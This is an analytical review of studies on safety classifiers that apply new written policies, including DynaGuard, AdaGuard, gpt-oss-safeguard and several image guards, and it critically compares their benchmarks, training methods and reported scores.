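Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on the 1B Llama model, using the financial set.

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original examples only (plain SFT) | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Originals duplicated | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Originals and shuffled category order | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Originals and deletion | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
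| Originals and editing | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Originals, deletion and editing | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.83 |

Duplicating the data didn't help, so the improvement can't come from the larger number of training examples. Nearly everything the plainly fine-tuned model flags is a violation, but it misses 45% of violations. Deletion helps somewhat, probably because the model can no longer rely on a fixed list with fixed codes.

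Editing alone gives the same F1 as duplication, but for the opposite reason. According to Liu and colleagues, the model becomes so sensitive that it flags everything. It has probably learned a new shortcut, which is to treat any unfamiliar policy as a sign of a violation. With editing alone, every altered policy in training comes with a violation, and safe prompts appear only with the original policy. The financial policy looks nothing like the original, so a model using this shortcut will flag every item. Deletion weakens the shortcut by adding altered policies paired with safe prompts. The ablation fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

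Even the combined data leave some of the shortcut. The counts above imply that 83% of the altered copies are violations, compared with 51% of the originals, and every example with a 13-category policy is a violation. The rise in recall from 0.55 to 0.78 could therefore partly reflect a lower threshold for flagging, which would also fit the fall in precision from 0.99 to 0.90. A measure that doesn't depend on the threshold, such as AUROC, would help to settle this. But the model also gets much better at naming the violated category, which a lower threshold wouldn't explain.

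Two of the precision figures are inconsistent. Before any fine-tuning, the 1B model catches 98% of the financial violations with a precision of 0.38, which is possible only if at most about 39% of the items are violations. A model that flagged every item would then have a precision of at most about 0.39, but the table lists 0.50 for editing alone. Either the model with editing alone flagged fewer items than the paper reports, or the two figures come from different sets of items.

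### How far the gains reach

With Augmented Policy Training, the 1B Llama model's verdict F1 on the financial set rises from 0.54 before fine-tuning to 0.83, level with the much bigger Granite Guardian. The model also scores 0.87 on Aegis, the same as with plain fine-tuning. The gains are greatest where the financial policy is least like the training list. For violations of financial services impartiality, Augmented Policy Training reduces the miss rate from 92% with plain fine-tuning to 45%.

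The 2B Gemma model gains nothing from Augmented Policy Training on the financial verdicts. It scores 0.81 before fine-tuning, 0.75 after plain fine-tuning and 0.80 after Augmented Policy Training, so the method only recovers most of what plain fine-tuning lost. Liu and colleagues tried the method only on these two small models, which they chose because guards have to be fast and cheap to run. They leave open whether it would help larger models, which may already adapt to a new policy from the prompt.

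Naming the violated category is still hard. On the financial set, plain fine-tuning lowers F1 on this task from 0.19 to 0.02 for Llama and to 0.01 for Gemma. Augmented Policy Training raises it to 0.39 for Llama and 0.34 for Gemma, but ShieldGemma-9B reaches 0.62 on the same items without this training.

The financial policy also wasn't completely new to the developers. They used 800 other financial items, along with some from Aegis, to validate their models during development. The models didn't train on these items, but development choices based on the validation results could still favour the financial policy.

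The other unseen tests are weaker evidence, because they contain only violations and a model that flagged everything would get perfect recall. On a medical ethics test, the 1B model's recall is 0.99 with Augmented Policy Training, but it was already 0.95 before fine-tuning, and the F1 for naming categories is only 0.14. On a test based on regulations and company policies, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.60 with plain fine-tuning and to 0.77 with Augmented Policy Training. Some Do-Not-Answer test items may also have been in the training data, because Ghosh and colleagues list Do-Not-Answer among the sources of the Aegis 2.0 prompts.

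### Recognising a harm without recognising the rule

Other studies find the same gap between judging content unsafe and identifying the rule it breaks. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a safety classifier on 19 lists of harms, varying which categories appeared in each prompt. They tested it on four datasets with other lists. For comparison, they trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same data with RSafe, an earlier method that keeps one fixed list in the prompt.

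The guard trained on varied lists and the one trained on a fixed list were almost equally accurate at judging whether an item was safe, at 92.8% and 91.6%. But the varied-list guard scored 79.7% on identifying which category applied, while the fixed-list guard scored 25.2%. When Li and colleagues stopped rewarding the correct category during training, the varied-list guard still scored 74.1%, so most of the gap remained. That guard's prompts also told it to name a category, however, so variety may not explain the whole difference. The starting model also matters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.5% on categories without any safety training, while the newer Qwen3-8B already scored 76.5% and rose only to 79.9% with training.

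In the same study, Llama Guard 3 scored 91.8% accuracy on verdicts and 6.0% on categories. Li and colleagues found that its answers kept to its own fixed output format and didn't identify the categories in the prompt. The 6% probably understates its ability, because Liu and colleagues used its official prompt format and measured a category F1 of 0.53 on the financial set. Still, a guard can evidently score above 90% on verdicts with lists it has never seen while making almost no use of those lists in its answers.

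In *PolicyMem*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a safety classifier can apply a new policy from its description alone. Their system converts each written policy into a region of the model's internal space and scores a case by how closely it aligns with each region, so a developer can add a policy without retraining. When they added the Aegis 2.0 categories with no labelled examples, detection of unsafe answers reached 92% of the level achieved by training on those categories. The system was much worse at identifying which policy had been violated, scoring 0.271 on mean average precision, which measures how highly it ranks the correct policies and has a maximum of 1. With 50 labelled examples per category, it recovered 93% of the performance of full training.

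The 92% doesn't show that the new descriptions were responsible for the detection. Safety lists overlap heavily, so a system trained on several will detect most of the harms on the next one. Asking the system to name the policy is a better test, because it has to tell the new descriptions apart.

Training on rules from outside safety can help a little. Ghosh and colleagues added 1,080 dialogues to a guard model's training data in which a model had to keep to a conversation's permitted topics. They then tested the guard on violating and compliant examples of financial, legal and medical advice and of sexual image requests. F1 rose in all four categories, from 0.722 to 0.748 for financial advice and from 0.699 to 0.772 for the image requests. These categories may not be entirely new to the guard, since the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy already includes "unauthorized advice".

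Adding policies doesn't guarantee wider transfer either. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard whose developers added policies from the training set of the PolicyGuardBench benchmark. The guard's score on the benchmark's test set rose from 64.78 to 70.26, but it improved only slightly on two other benchmarks, including Hoover and colleagues' test of business rules.

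## Guards trained on thousands of written policies

Most of the guards described so far learned from a single list of harms. Hoover and colleagues at the University of Maryland and the bank Capital One trained DynaGuard on 40,000 written policies. The experiments with artificial rules suggest that variety in training teaches a model to read rules. If so, the effect should be visible in DynaGuard.

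### How DynaGuard learned

The researchers began with about 500 handwritten rules. To keep these varied, they gave the writers 25 general topics, such as tone, discounts and medical privacy, and 204 industries to choose from. They used three commercial language models to expand the set to 5,000 rules, and removed ambiguous ones by hand. Most are ordinary business instructions, such as to give no discounts, or to accept returns only for orders from the last 60 days.

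The researchers made each policy by sampling rules on a common theme and having a language model paraphrase them. The median policy has three or four rules. Language models also wrote conversations between a customer and a company's chatbot to go with the policies. In some, the customer tries to trick the chatbot into breaking a rule, and in others the chatbot almost follows a rule but still breaks it.

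Even a strong model makes mistakes when it checks a conversation against a long policy, so the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judge one rule at a time. A conversation *x* violates a policy if it violates any of the rules *r*₁ to *r*ₙ:

violation = *v*(*r*₁, *x*) or *v*(*r*₂, *x*) or … or *v*(*r*ₙ, *x*)

DynaGuard receives the whole policy and must reach a single verdict across all its rules, so small errors on individual rules add up. If a model wrongly reports a violation on 1% of rules, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 13% of compliant conversations under a policy of 14 rules, since 1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 0.13. Human annotators checked 743 of the harder training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

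The researchers started with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open language models from Alibaba. SFT used 80,000 examples. Half came from the new dataset, DynaBench, and half from four existing safety datasets, whose labels the researchers had converted into simple policies such as "Do not print harmful content". A third of the examples included written reasoning before the verdict. The researchers then used RL on 11,000 examples.

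The test set has 543 conversations, and none of its individual rules appear in training. The test policies, with a median of ten rules, are also longer than the training policies. People wrote a description of each scenario, and language models helped turn the descriptions into dialogue.

Some items are hard to judge from alarming words alone. One policy forbids bringing up tax-haven topics like shell companies, and the chatbot recommends a business in the Caymans that sells seashells, which is allowed. Another forbids revealing when gym members have appointments. A user asks for morning slots if a certain member is training on 15 August and afternoon slots otherwise. The chatbot breaks the rule by offering morning slots, even though it doesn't mention the member.

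### Results on new business rules

DynaGuard-8B, the largest version, has an F1 of 73.1% on this test, compared with 60.7% for the Qwen3 model it started from and 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini. Llama Guard 3 scores 13.1%, but the researchers gave it the policy as one extra category after its 14 usual harms, so it may well have kept checking for those harms.

The test contains 267 violations and 276 compliant conversations, so a model that flagged everything would have an F1 score of 65.9%, higher than the untrained Qwen3's. DynaGuard was far more selective when Feng and colleagues ran it on the same test, with 88.0% precision, 68.9% recall and 80.1% accuracy.

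An experiment in which Hoover and colleagues varied the 4B model's training data is more informative about transfer. The table gives F1 on DynaBench and on WildGuard, a test of ordinary harmful content. All three trained versions were trained on the same amount of data.

| Training data | WildGuard | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-4B) | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets only | 79.6% | 33.3% |
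| DynaBench only | 68.0% | 75.4% |
| Half of each | 77.2% | 66.7% |

Training on business rules added 27 points on harmful content, even though the DynaBench training data has no safety categories, while training on safety data added less than seven points on business rules. Varied policies therefore carried over to a new domain much better than a narrow set of harms did. The untrained 4B model has an F1 of 26.7% on DynaBench, so it must miss most of the violations there, and part of the gain on that benchmark could come simply from flagging more often.

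Adding reasoning examples and RL to training improved a 4B model's score on the distant domain, WildGuard, but not on the near one, DynaBench. When trained only on DynaBench verdicts, the model scored 53.2% on WildGuard and 75.9% on DynaBench. With reasoning and RL, it scored 68.0% on WildGuard and 75.4% on DynaBench. The experiment added both at once, so it doesn't separate their effects. Beyond 11,000 examples, more RL improved validation results on DynaBench but worsened them on the safety data.

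Hoover and colleagues also tested DynaGuard on policies from outside their own collection, using IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in the JSON data format. Another model, Ministral-8B, answered the benchmark's 541 prompts and failed on 232 of them. DynaGuard then judged each answer, with the prompt's instructions, word for word, as the policy. It caught 157 of the failures and wrongly flagged 43 of the 309 correct answers, for an accuracy of 78.2%. When Ministral tried again with DynaGuard's explanations, its score rose by about six points, while feedback from three older guards didn't help.

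This is good evidence that DynaGuard can use rules from another source, but weaker evidence that its training was responsible. The comparison leaves out the original Qwen3-8B, which might have performed similarly. Formatting rules also weren't entirely absent from the training data, since one example in its labelling instructions is a rule that output must be in JSON.

DynaGuard's errors depend more on the logic of a rule than on its subject. The 8B model was wrong on only 1.4% of items designed around industry-specific policies. It was wrong on 53.4% of items that required counting, 60.7% of those with multi-clause rules and 73.4% of those that required factual knowledge, all worse than a coin toss. A policy from an unfamiliar industry seems easy to apply, at least when the rule itself is simple.

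### AdaGuard and its paired changes

AdaGuard judges records of what an agent did instead of conversations. Each record contains the user's request, the agent's messages and actions, and the results its tools returned. Feng and colleagues built the AdaptiveSafety dataset from such records. It has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, with policies of 1 to 100 rules. It has far fewer examples than DynaBench, but they are varied more deliberately.

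Some examples keep the same record but change the policy. For instance, an agent sends a document, which one version of the policy allows and the other forbids. The changes may involve permissions, conditions, thresholds or exceptions, whereas the edits in Augmented Policy Training only made policies stricter. Other examples keep the same policy but change the record, such as whether the agent has authorisation, or whether it carries out an action or refuses.

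A third group changes only the presentation. It includes policies with reordered rules, renamed identifiers, or extra rules that are relevant to the record but that the agent didn't break. AdaGuard can't memorise what "R2" stands for, because it can mean something different in every policy. The extra rules make it risky to pick whichever rule mentions the same operation as the record.

The model writes a short analysis and then lists the identifiers of all the violated rules, in the policy's order, or reports that there are none. Its training began with SFT on Qwen3Guard, a guard with a fixed list of harms, and continued with RL that rewards the exact list. The reward uses two scores between 0 and 1:

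overlap = 2 × (rules in both lists) / (length of predicted list + length of correct list)

order = 2 × (longest sequence in both lists in the same order) / (the same total)

An exact answer earns a reward of 1. The right rules in the wrong order earn 0.8 + 0.15 × order. Any other valid answer earns −0.5 + overlap + 0.25 × order, minus a small penalty if it is long. An invalid answer earns −1. Suppose a policy has five rules, R1 to R5, and the agent broke R2 and R5. Ignoring the length penalty, the rewards are as follows.

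| Model's answer | Overlap | Order | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2, R5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R5, R2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| R2, R4, R5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| No violation | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| R9 | invalid | invalid | −1 |

A reward for the verdict alone would treat "R2" as fully correct, since the agent did violate the policy. Here, training can penalise that answer. Suppose four of eight sampled answers are exact, two are "R2" and two are "no violation". The mean reward is 0.46, and the two "R2" answers score below it, so training makes them slightly less likely.

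AdaGuard-8B has an accuracy of 89.5% on its own test and gives exactly the right list of violations in 77.1% of cases. The 77.1% includes compliant cases, where the right list is empty. The published precision and recall imply that it got 484 of the 500 compliant cases right, so it gave the exact list in 287 of the 500 violating cases, or 57%. GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model, gave the exact list in 52.7% of all cases.

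It isn't clear which part of the method produced these results. Feng and colleagues ran no ablations, and all their results come from single runs. SFT alone brought the 8B model to 88.4%, and the 4B model's accuracy fell slightly after RL, from 89.9% to 89.3%. The evaluation software also changed between the two stages. Most of the improvement came before RL, which suggests that the data was responsible.

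### Each guard on the other's test

Feng and colleagues ran both families of guard on both tests. About half the items in each test are violations, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%.

| Model | DynaBench | AdaptiveSafety |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-4B | 74.2% | 67.3% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 80.1% | 64.1% |
| AdaGuard-0.6B | 51.4% | 82.6% |
| AdaGuard-4B | 71.8% | 89.3% |
| AdaGuard-8B | 76.8% | 89.5% |
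| GPT-5.2 | 83.1% | 76.1% |

Each guard does best on the test that came with its own training data. DynaGuard-8B scores 16 points lower on AdaGuard's test, AdaptiveSafety, than on its own test, DynaBench. AdaGuard-8B scores about 13 points lower on DynaBench than on AdaptiveSafety. Because the tests differ in difficulty, it is fairer to compare the two guards on the same test. DynaGuard trails AdaGuard by 25 points on AdaptiveSafety, while AdaGuard trails DynaGuard by only three on DynaBench.

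AdaGuard's 11,000 carefully paired examples may teach a guard to apply unfamiliar rules better than DynaGuard's 80,000 looser ones, but the comparison has two problems. DynaGuard learned mostly from conversations, so it may be failing to understand logs of tool calls rather than failing to apply new rules. AdaGuard also benefits more from the similarity between its own test and its training data. Hoover and colleagues made DynaGuard's test separately from its training set, with different rules. Feng and colleagues separated AdaGuard's training and test data less strictly, by keeping related variants of an example on the same side of the split.

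GPT-5.2's results suggest that a guard benefits from being tested on data labelled like its training data. GPT-5.2 beats both guards on DynaBench but falls 13 points behind AdaGuard-8B on AdaptiveSafety, where it catches 93.8% of violations with a precision of only 69.3%. It may apply the rules badly, or it may distinguish attempts from violations differently from whoever labelled the data. AdaGuard had thousands of examples from which to learn how the labellers made that distinction.

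A guard's accuracy on its own benchmark can be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. The clearest example is the smallest AdaGuard, which is 82.6% accurate on its own benchmark, AdaptiveSafety, but close to chance on DynaBench. Going from the 4B to the 8B AdaGuard adds only 0.2 points on AdaptiveSafety but five on DynaBench. The larger DynaGuard is better than the smaller one on its own benchmark but worse on the other.

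Feng and colleagues say that the DynaBench result doesn't establish zero-shot transfer, meaning success on a kind of task that was absent from training. That seems right. AdaGuard can apply rules from another collection with some success, but at 76.8% it is far from reliable, and nobody has measured how different the two collections are.

### A guard that reasons over the policy

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, 20b and 120b, and writes out its reasoning about a supplied policy before giving a verdict. OpenAI claims that this reasoning helps the model generalise to newly written policies. Little about its training is public, so outsiders cannot easily check how new any policy is to the model.

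OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, using RL on labelling tasks that rewarded agreement with human experts. The open models are fine-tuned versions of its general gpt-oss models. OpenAI's technical report on the safeguard models, *Performance and baseline evaluations* (2025), states that training used no additional biological or cybersecurity data and did not directly optimize the written reasoning. Neither document gives the number of training policies, their subjects, or their overlap with the test policies.

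In OpenAI's internal test, the model receives several policies at once and must label an item correctly under all of them. The 120b model did so 46.3% of the time and the 20b model 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the gpt-oss models they came from. Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%.

An item counts as correct only if the model makes no mistakes on any of its policies, so accuracy on each policy is higher than these numbers. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were, but if there were five and errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each policy, and the original model's 32.5% to about 80%. OpenAI's user guide says that each additional policy in the prompt causes a small but meaningful loss of accuracy.

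On two public tests, the advantage over the original models shrinks to 2–5 F1 points. Either those tests leave less room for improvement, or the internal policies were closer to the training policies.

### Where ordinary classifiers still win

OpenAI concedes that well-trained classifiers can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests considering a trained classifier for more complex risks. The company first runs small, fast classifiers to find content in a domain such as biology or self-harm, then uses Safety Reasoner to examine what they select.

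*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside comparison. Its classifier, built at the company Reflection, applies one fixed policy of 14 harm categories without taking the policy's text as input. It was trained on about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 with probabilities supplied by a larger model. The researchers put the same policy in gpt-oss-safeguard's prompt and tested all the models on their own benchmark.

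| Model | F1, user requests | F1, assistant responses |
|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5% | 67.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5% | 80.3% |

This fits OpenAI's advice, but the last row complicates it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model also given the policy in its prompt, nearly ties with the dedicated classifier on requests. So a model can read a policy at the time of use without scoring 12 points lower. Much of the gap on requests comes from gpt-oss-safeguard itself, which is a year older and activates fewer weights for each token.

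The ranking also depends on how many false alarms are allowed. When each model may flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard catches 78.6% of the harmful ones, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 66.1% and DeepSeek 46.6%. Ovalle and colleagues explain that a reasoning model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust the threshold.

None of this says much about new policies, since the comparison was on the one policy that Iris Content Guard had learned.

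### Outside tests with new policies

gpt-oss-safeguard does use the text of a policy, at least in one setting. *PolicyGuard* (2026) applies the 20b model to prompts that programmers send to coding agents, to stop them from leaking confidential data. With a full written policy, it classified 96.8% of 927 test prompts correctly. With a one-line instruction it managed 64.6%, and with irrelevant text of similar length 61.4%. Rewriting the policy as a structured rubric in JSON cost about six points, so the form of the text matters as well as its content.

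gpt-oss-safeguard-20b may adapt less well to changes in a familiar category than to a new one. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), which presents a competing guard, tested the model on newly added e-commerce policies and on policies that widened or narrowed existing harm categories. On the new policies, its precision was 0.99 and its recall 0.64, so it missed about a third of violations but raised almost no false alarms. On the altered categories, precision fell to 0.52 and recall rose to 0.95. The model may keep flagging what a category usually covers after the policy has narrowed it, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

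YuFeng-XGuard did better on both of these tests, with F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.75. But in Feng and colleagues' comparison, its accuracy on DynaBench was 50.1%, no better than guessing. The way they adapted its output format may explain some of this. Even so, it is another guard that does well with new policies on its developers' benchmark and badly on someone else's.

The most demanding outside test is *SafePyramid*, by Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne. They argue that many DynaBench rules, such as never using emojis, test instruction following more than safety judgement. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations in ten areas of safety, including privacy, fraud and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, and a model has to name exactly the rules that the conversation violates.

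The easiest policies have about 16 independent rules. The middle level adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can make a rule stricter. The hardest level keeps this structure but rewrites everything using the concepts of an invented framework, so that a model can't rely on prior assumptions about safety. The table gives the share of cases in which a model returned exactly the right set of rules.

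| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Exact match over 16 rules is a harsh measure. If errors were independent, DynaGuard's 6.5% would correspond to about 84% accuracy per rule, and gpt-oss-safeguard's 46.5% to about 95%. Still, only about a third of the rules are violated, so always answering "not violated" would give 66% accuracy per rule. Some of the apparent errors may come from wrong labels, which were set by votes among language models. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels in a sample.

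gpt-oss-safeguard-120b can apply rules with exceptions when somebody else has found the ones that interact, so its drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is mostly not due to an inability to understand exceptions. It scores 42.3% in the one-rule-at-a-time version, where the researchers organise the relevant exceptions and conditions beforehand. GPT-5.5 gains much less from this help on average, so it is probably better at finding the interacting rules itself.

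Both models still score poorly on the invented framework when the rules are organised. GPT-5.5 scores 12.1% and gpt-oss-safeguard 8.0% when the rules are applied one at a time. The policies at this level are slightly longer as well as stranger, but length is unlikely to have caused such a large drop.

Models still take shortcuts even with ordinary vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues examined errors on the independent rules and often found that a model had matched keywords in the conversation without checking who made a claim or whether the speaker was denying it. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a chatbot's negated mention of a forbidden behaviour as an endorsement of it.

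## Image classifiers shown the same picture under opposite policies

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, which tests how well guards that check images apply unfamiliar policies. It applies five policies to the same 62 pairs of images. Each pair contains a harmful image and a copy in which an image editor has changed only the harmful part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera.

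Google's Gemini model wrote the policies, which run from L1, the most permissive, to L5. L1 permits all speech except things like targeted threats and fraud. L2 has no rule against sexual content, and L3 resembles the rules of an ordinary platform. L4 forbids mocking national traditions or flaunting wealth. L5 is the code of an imaginary theocracy and bans pictures of kissing, gambling and nude statues.

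Human annotators labelled the images under each policy. No image violates L1, while 59% violate L5. L1 allows a picture of self-harm, and L5 prohibits a picture of a couple embracing, which most people would find harmless.

### Training on one policy and testing on five

Piao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that takes images and text. Each copy was trained on a single policy level and tested on all five. Scores are F1 in percent, except at L1, where they are accuracy because there are no violations to find.

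| Training | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 20.6 | 37.4 | 70.9 | 70.3 |
| SFT on L1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RL on L1 | 50.0 | 20.6 | 35.0 | 71.0 | 65.7 |
| SFT on L4 | 62.7 | 14.6 | 41.0 | 73.7 | 58.4 |
| RL on L4 | 43.2 | 19.2 | 38.6 | 75.2 | 73.6 |
| SFT on L5 | 40.7 | 19.2 | 41.0 | 73.0 | 84.4 |
| RL on L5 | 42.4 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 71.6 | 72.9 |

SFT on L1 produced a model that calls every image safe. This was nearly inevitable, because "safe" was the right answer to every training example and the policy never changed. RL on L1 did not produce such a model.

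Piao and colleagues attribute the difference to where the training answers come from. SFT pushes a model towards answers that somebody else wrote, which can distort what the model already knows. RL trains on the model's own answers, so it disturbs the model less. Applying a new policy is a form of instruction following, so a model that keeps its general ability to follow instructions should be better at it.

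The results support the claim that RL preserves existing abilities, but not the claim that it teaches a model to adapt. On the four levels a model didn't train on, RL averaged 48.1 after training on L1, 43.7 after L4 and 42.6 after L5. The untrained model averaged 49.8, 43.9 and 44.1 on the same levels. SFT scored slightly higher than RL after L4 (44.2) and L5 (43.5), so RL's advantage over SFT in this experiment comes entirely from L1.

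RL also barely taught the model the policy it was trained on. Accuracy on L1 rose by 2.5 points, or three images if the test has 118, as the scores imply. The model could have earned full reward by answering "safe" every time. Perhaps the untrained model always answered "unsafe" for some images, so RL had no "safe" answers to reinforce. At L5, flagging every image would give an F1 of 74.2, and only the model trained on L5 with SFT beats that.

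*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure whether training damages old abilities but provide little evidence about whether it adds new ones. This broader criticism also applies here.

### SafeGuard-VL

Piao and colleagues trained their guard, SafeGuard-VL, in two stages. The first teaches it to describe harmful images without judging them. Qwen2.5-VL tends to leave disturbing details out of its captions, so a more permissive model adds them, and Qwen trains on about 100,000 corrected captions. The second stage gives the model images with policies and uses RL to reward correct verdicts.

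On UnsafeBench, a test of ordinary harmful images, training on captions alone raised F1 from 41.7 to 67.0, and adding RL raised it to 72.2. The caption training contained no policies, so most of this improvement comes from recognising harm better.

Comparing SafeGuard-VL with QwenGuard-7B, an earlier guard, isolates the effect of the training method more cleanly. QwenGuard used SFT, and Piao and colleagues trained a version of SafeGuard-VL on the same data using only RL.

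| | QwenGuard-7B (SFT) | SafeGuard-VL (RL only) | Untrained Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark matching the training data | 84.6 | 71.8 | 57.1 |
| UnsafeBench | 43.6 | 62.4 | 41.7 |
| SafeEditBench | 32.8 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| General questions about images | 36.0 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Supervised fine-tuning did a lot of damage. When asked how many cars were approaching in a photograph, QwenGuard returned a safety assessment. Reinforcement learning avoided this and improved the recognition of harm, but the resulting model was slightly worse than the untrained one at applying SafeEditBench's five policies. Training on edited pairs like those in the test brought the score to 49.4, less than a point above the untrained model's.

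### Verdicts from facts and rules

Song and colleagues built a larger test, PolicyShiftBench, with 2,000 items drawn from 265 images. Its 28 policies cover seven kinds of risk, including regulated goods, brands, cultural sensitivity and privacy. Each policy suits a particular setting, such as a family site, a newsroom or a pharmacy.

Three vision models first record facts about each image, such as whether it shows alcohol, and a majority vote settles disagreements. Short programs then turn the facts into verdicts. A photograph of someone drinking beer passes the policy for mainstream social media, which blocks hard drugs, cannabis and tobacco, but violates the policy for an online pharmacy, which blocks hard drugs and any act of consumption. Since nobody labels the image as a whole, anyone who doubts a verdict can trace it to a particular fact or rule. Human reviewers judged 95% of the labels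 reasonable.

Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk, and an image is a violation if any of them blocks it. The guard also has to name the kind of risk. Sixteen of the policies appear in training, and the other 12 appear only in a separate half of the test.

### The Policy Shift Score

The Policy Shift Score measures whether a model changes its verdict when it should. It groups test items that share an image and a kind of risk, and then finds every pair of policies in the group that require opposite verdicts. For each group,

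group score = (pairs with both verdicts right) / (all pairs that require opposite verdicts)

The Policy Shift Score is the mean of the group scores, so an image with many policies counts no more than an image with few.

For example, three of the held-out cultural policies block different things, leaving aside their rules on gestures and manners. The halal and kosher policy blocks pork and alcohol, the policy for Hindu communities blocks beef, and the policy for traditional Japanese settings blocks tattoos. A model might judge a photograph of steak with wine and another of bacon under each policy.

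| | Halal and kosher | Hindu | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak and wine, correct verdict | block | block | pass |
| Steak and wine, model's verdict | block | pass | pass |
| Bacon, correct verdict | block | pass | pass |
| Bacon, model's verdict | block | pass | pass |

For the steak, the Japanese policy requires the opposite verdict from the halal and Hindu policies, which gives two pairs. The model gets both verdicts right only in the halal and Japanese pair, so the group score is 0.5. For the bacon, it gets both pairs right and scores 1. Its Policy Shift Score is 0.75, and its accuracy is 83%.

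A model that ignores the policy, for example by blocking everything, scores zero because it gives the same verdict on each picture under both policies. Random guessing scores about 25%. A score far below that therefore indicates that the model keeps its verdict when the policy changes, not just that it makes many mistakes.

### Two training stages and a pair loss

Song and colleagues trained their guard, PolicyShiftGuard, from the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL. The first stage is SFT on 3,000 examples with the 16 training policies. The policies' order and identifiers vary between examples, as in AdaGuard's training. The answers are a few tokens long.

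The second stage uses 1,908 counterfactual pairs, each matching a policy that blocks an image with one that permits it. It adds two further policies for each kind of risk, none of which appear in the test. Besides the usual loss for each answer, training includes a pair loss:

pair loss = max(0, *m* − [*s*(blocking policy) − *s*(permitting policy)])

*s* is the model's score for the verdict "violation", and *m* is the margin by which *s* should be higher under the blocking policy than under the permitting one. Suppose *m* is 1 and the score under the blocking policy is 2.0. If the policy doesn't affect the score, the score under the permitting policy is also 2.0 and the loss is 1. If it falls to 1.4, the loss is 0.4, and at 1.0 or below the loss is zero. Both scores could still be high enough to produce the verdict "violation", so other loss terms train each verdict separately.

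### Results on trained and held-out policies

The table gives accuracy and the Policy Shift Score (PSS), in percent, for each half of the test. All the test images are new to PolicyShiftGuard, including those in the half with policies it was trained on.

| Model | Accuracy, trained | PSS, trained | Accuracy, held-out | PSS, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.5 | 9.5 | 50.7 | 0.0 |
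| SafeGuard-VL (RL only) | 55.8 | 6.3 | 51.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.1 | 45.4 | 78.3 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 86.6 | 79.0 | 61.1 | 50.5 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 86.3 | 73.8 | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Humans | 88 | – | 90 | – |

The 7B guard is 16 points less accurate on held-out policies than on the ones it was trained on. The held-out policies can't be much harder, since Gemini scores eight points higher on them than on the training policies and people score two points higher. The guard's drop is therefore mostly due to the policies being new to it. The 3B guard is as accurate as the 7B on training policies but drops 25 points on held-out ones, so the larger model generalises better.

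One unusual policy explains why the 7B guard trails Gemini in accuracy on held-out policies but leads it by 14 points on the Policy Shift Score. The policy, for an identity-verification service, accepts only pictures of identity documents or bank cards and blocks everything else. Privacy policies in training do the opposite. For example, the one for property listings blocks identity documents.

On the 150 items with this inverted policy, the 7B guard is right 15.3% of the time, its base Qwen model 4.7%, GPT-5.4 51.3%, and Gemini 92.0%. On the other 850 held-out items, the breakdown by kind of risk implies an accuracy of 79.5% for the guard and 75.9% for Gemini, so Gemini's overall lead comes entirely from the inverted policy. This policy can't contribute to the Policy Shift Score, because the score is based on pairs of policies that require opposite verdicts on the same image, and this is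 the only held-out privacy policy.

The other held-out policies are much closer to the training policies. The pharmacy policy differs from a second-stage policy for an anti-addiction site only in allowing pictures of cannabis. The held-out policy against spam has the same rules as a second-stage policy for a political news site, plus a ban on web links. The guard handles changes of this size fairly well but fails on the one policy that reverses what counts as acceptable. A single policy is weak evidence about reversals in general, but Gemini's score of 92% on it shows that the rule is clear enough to follow.

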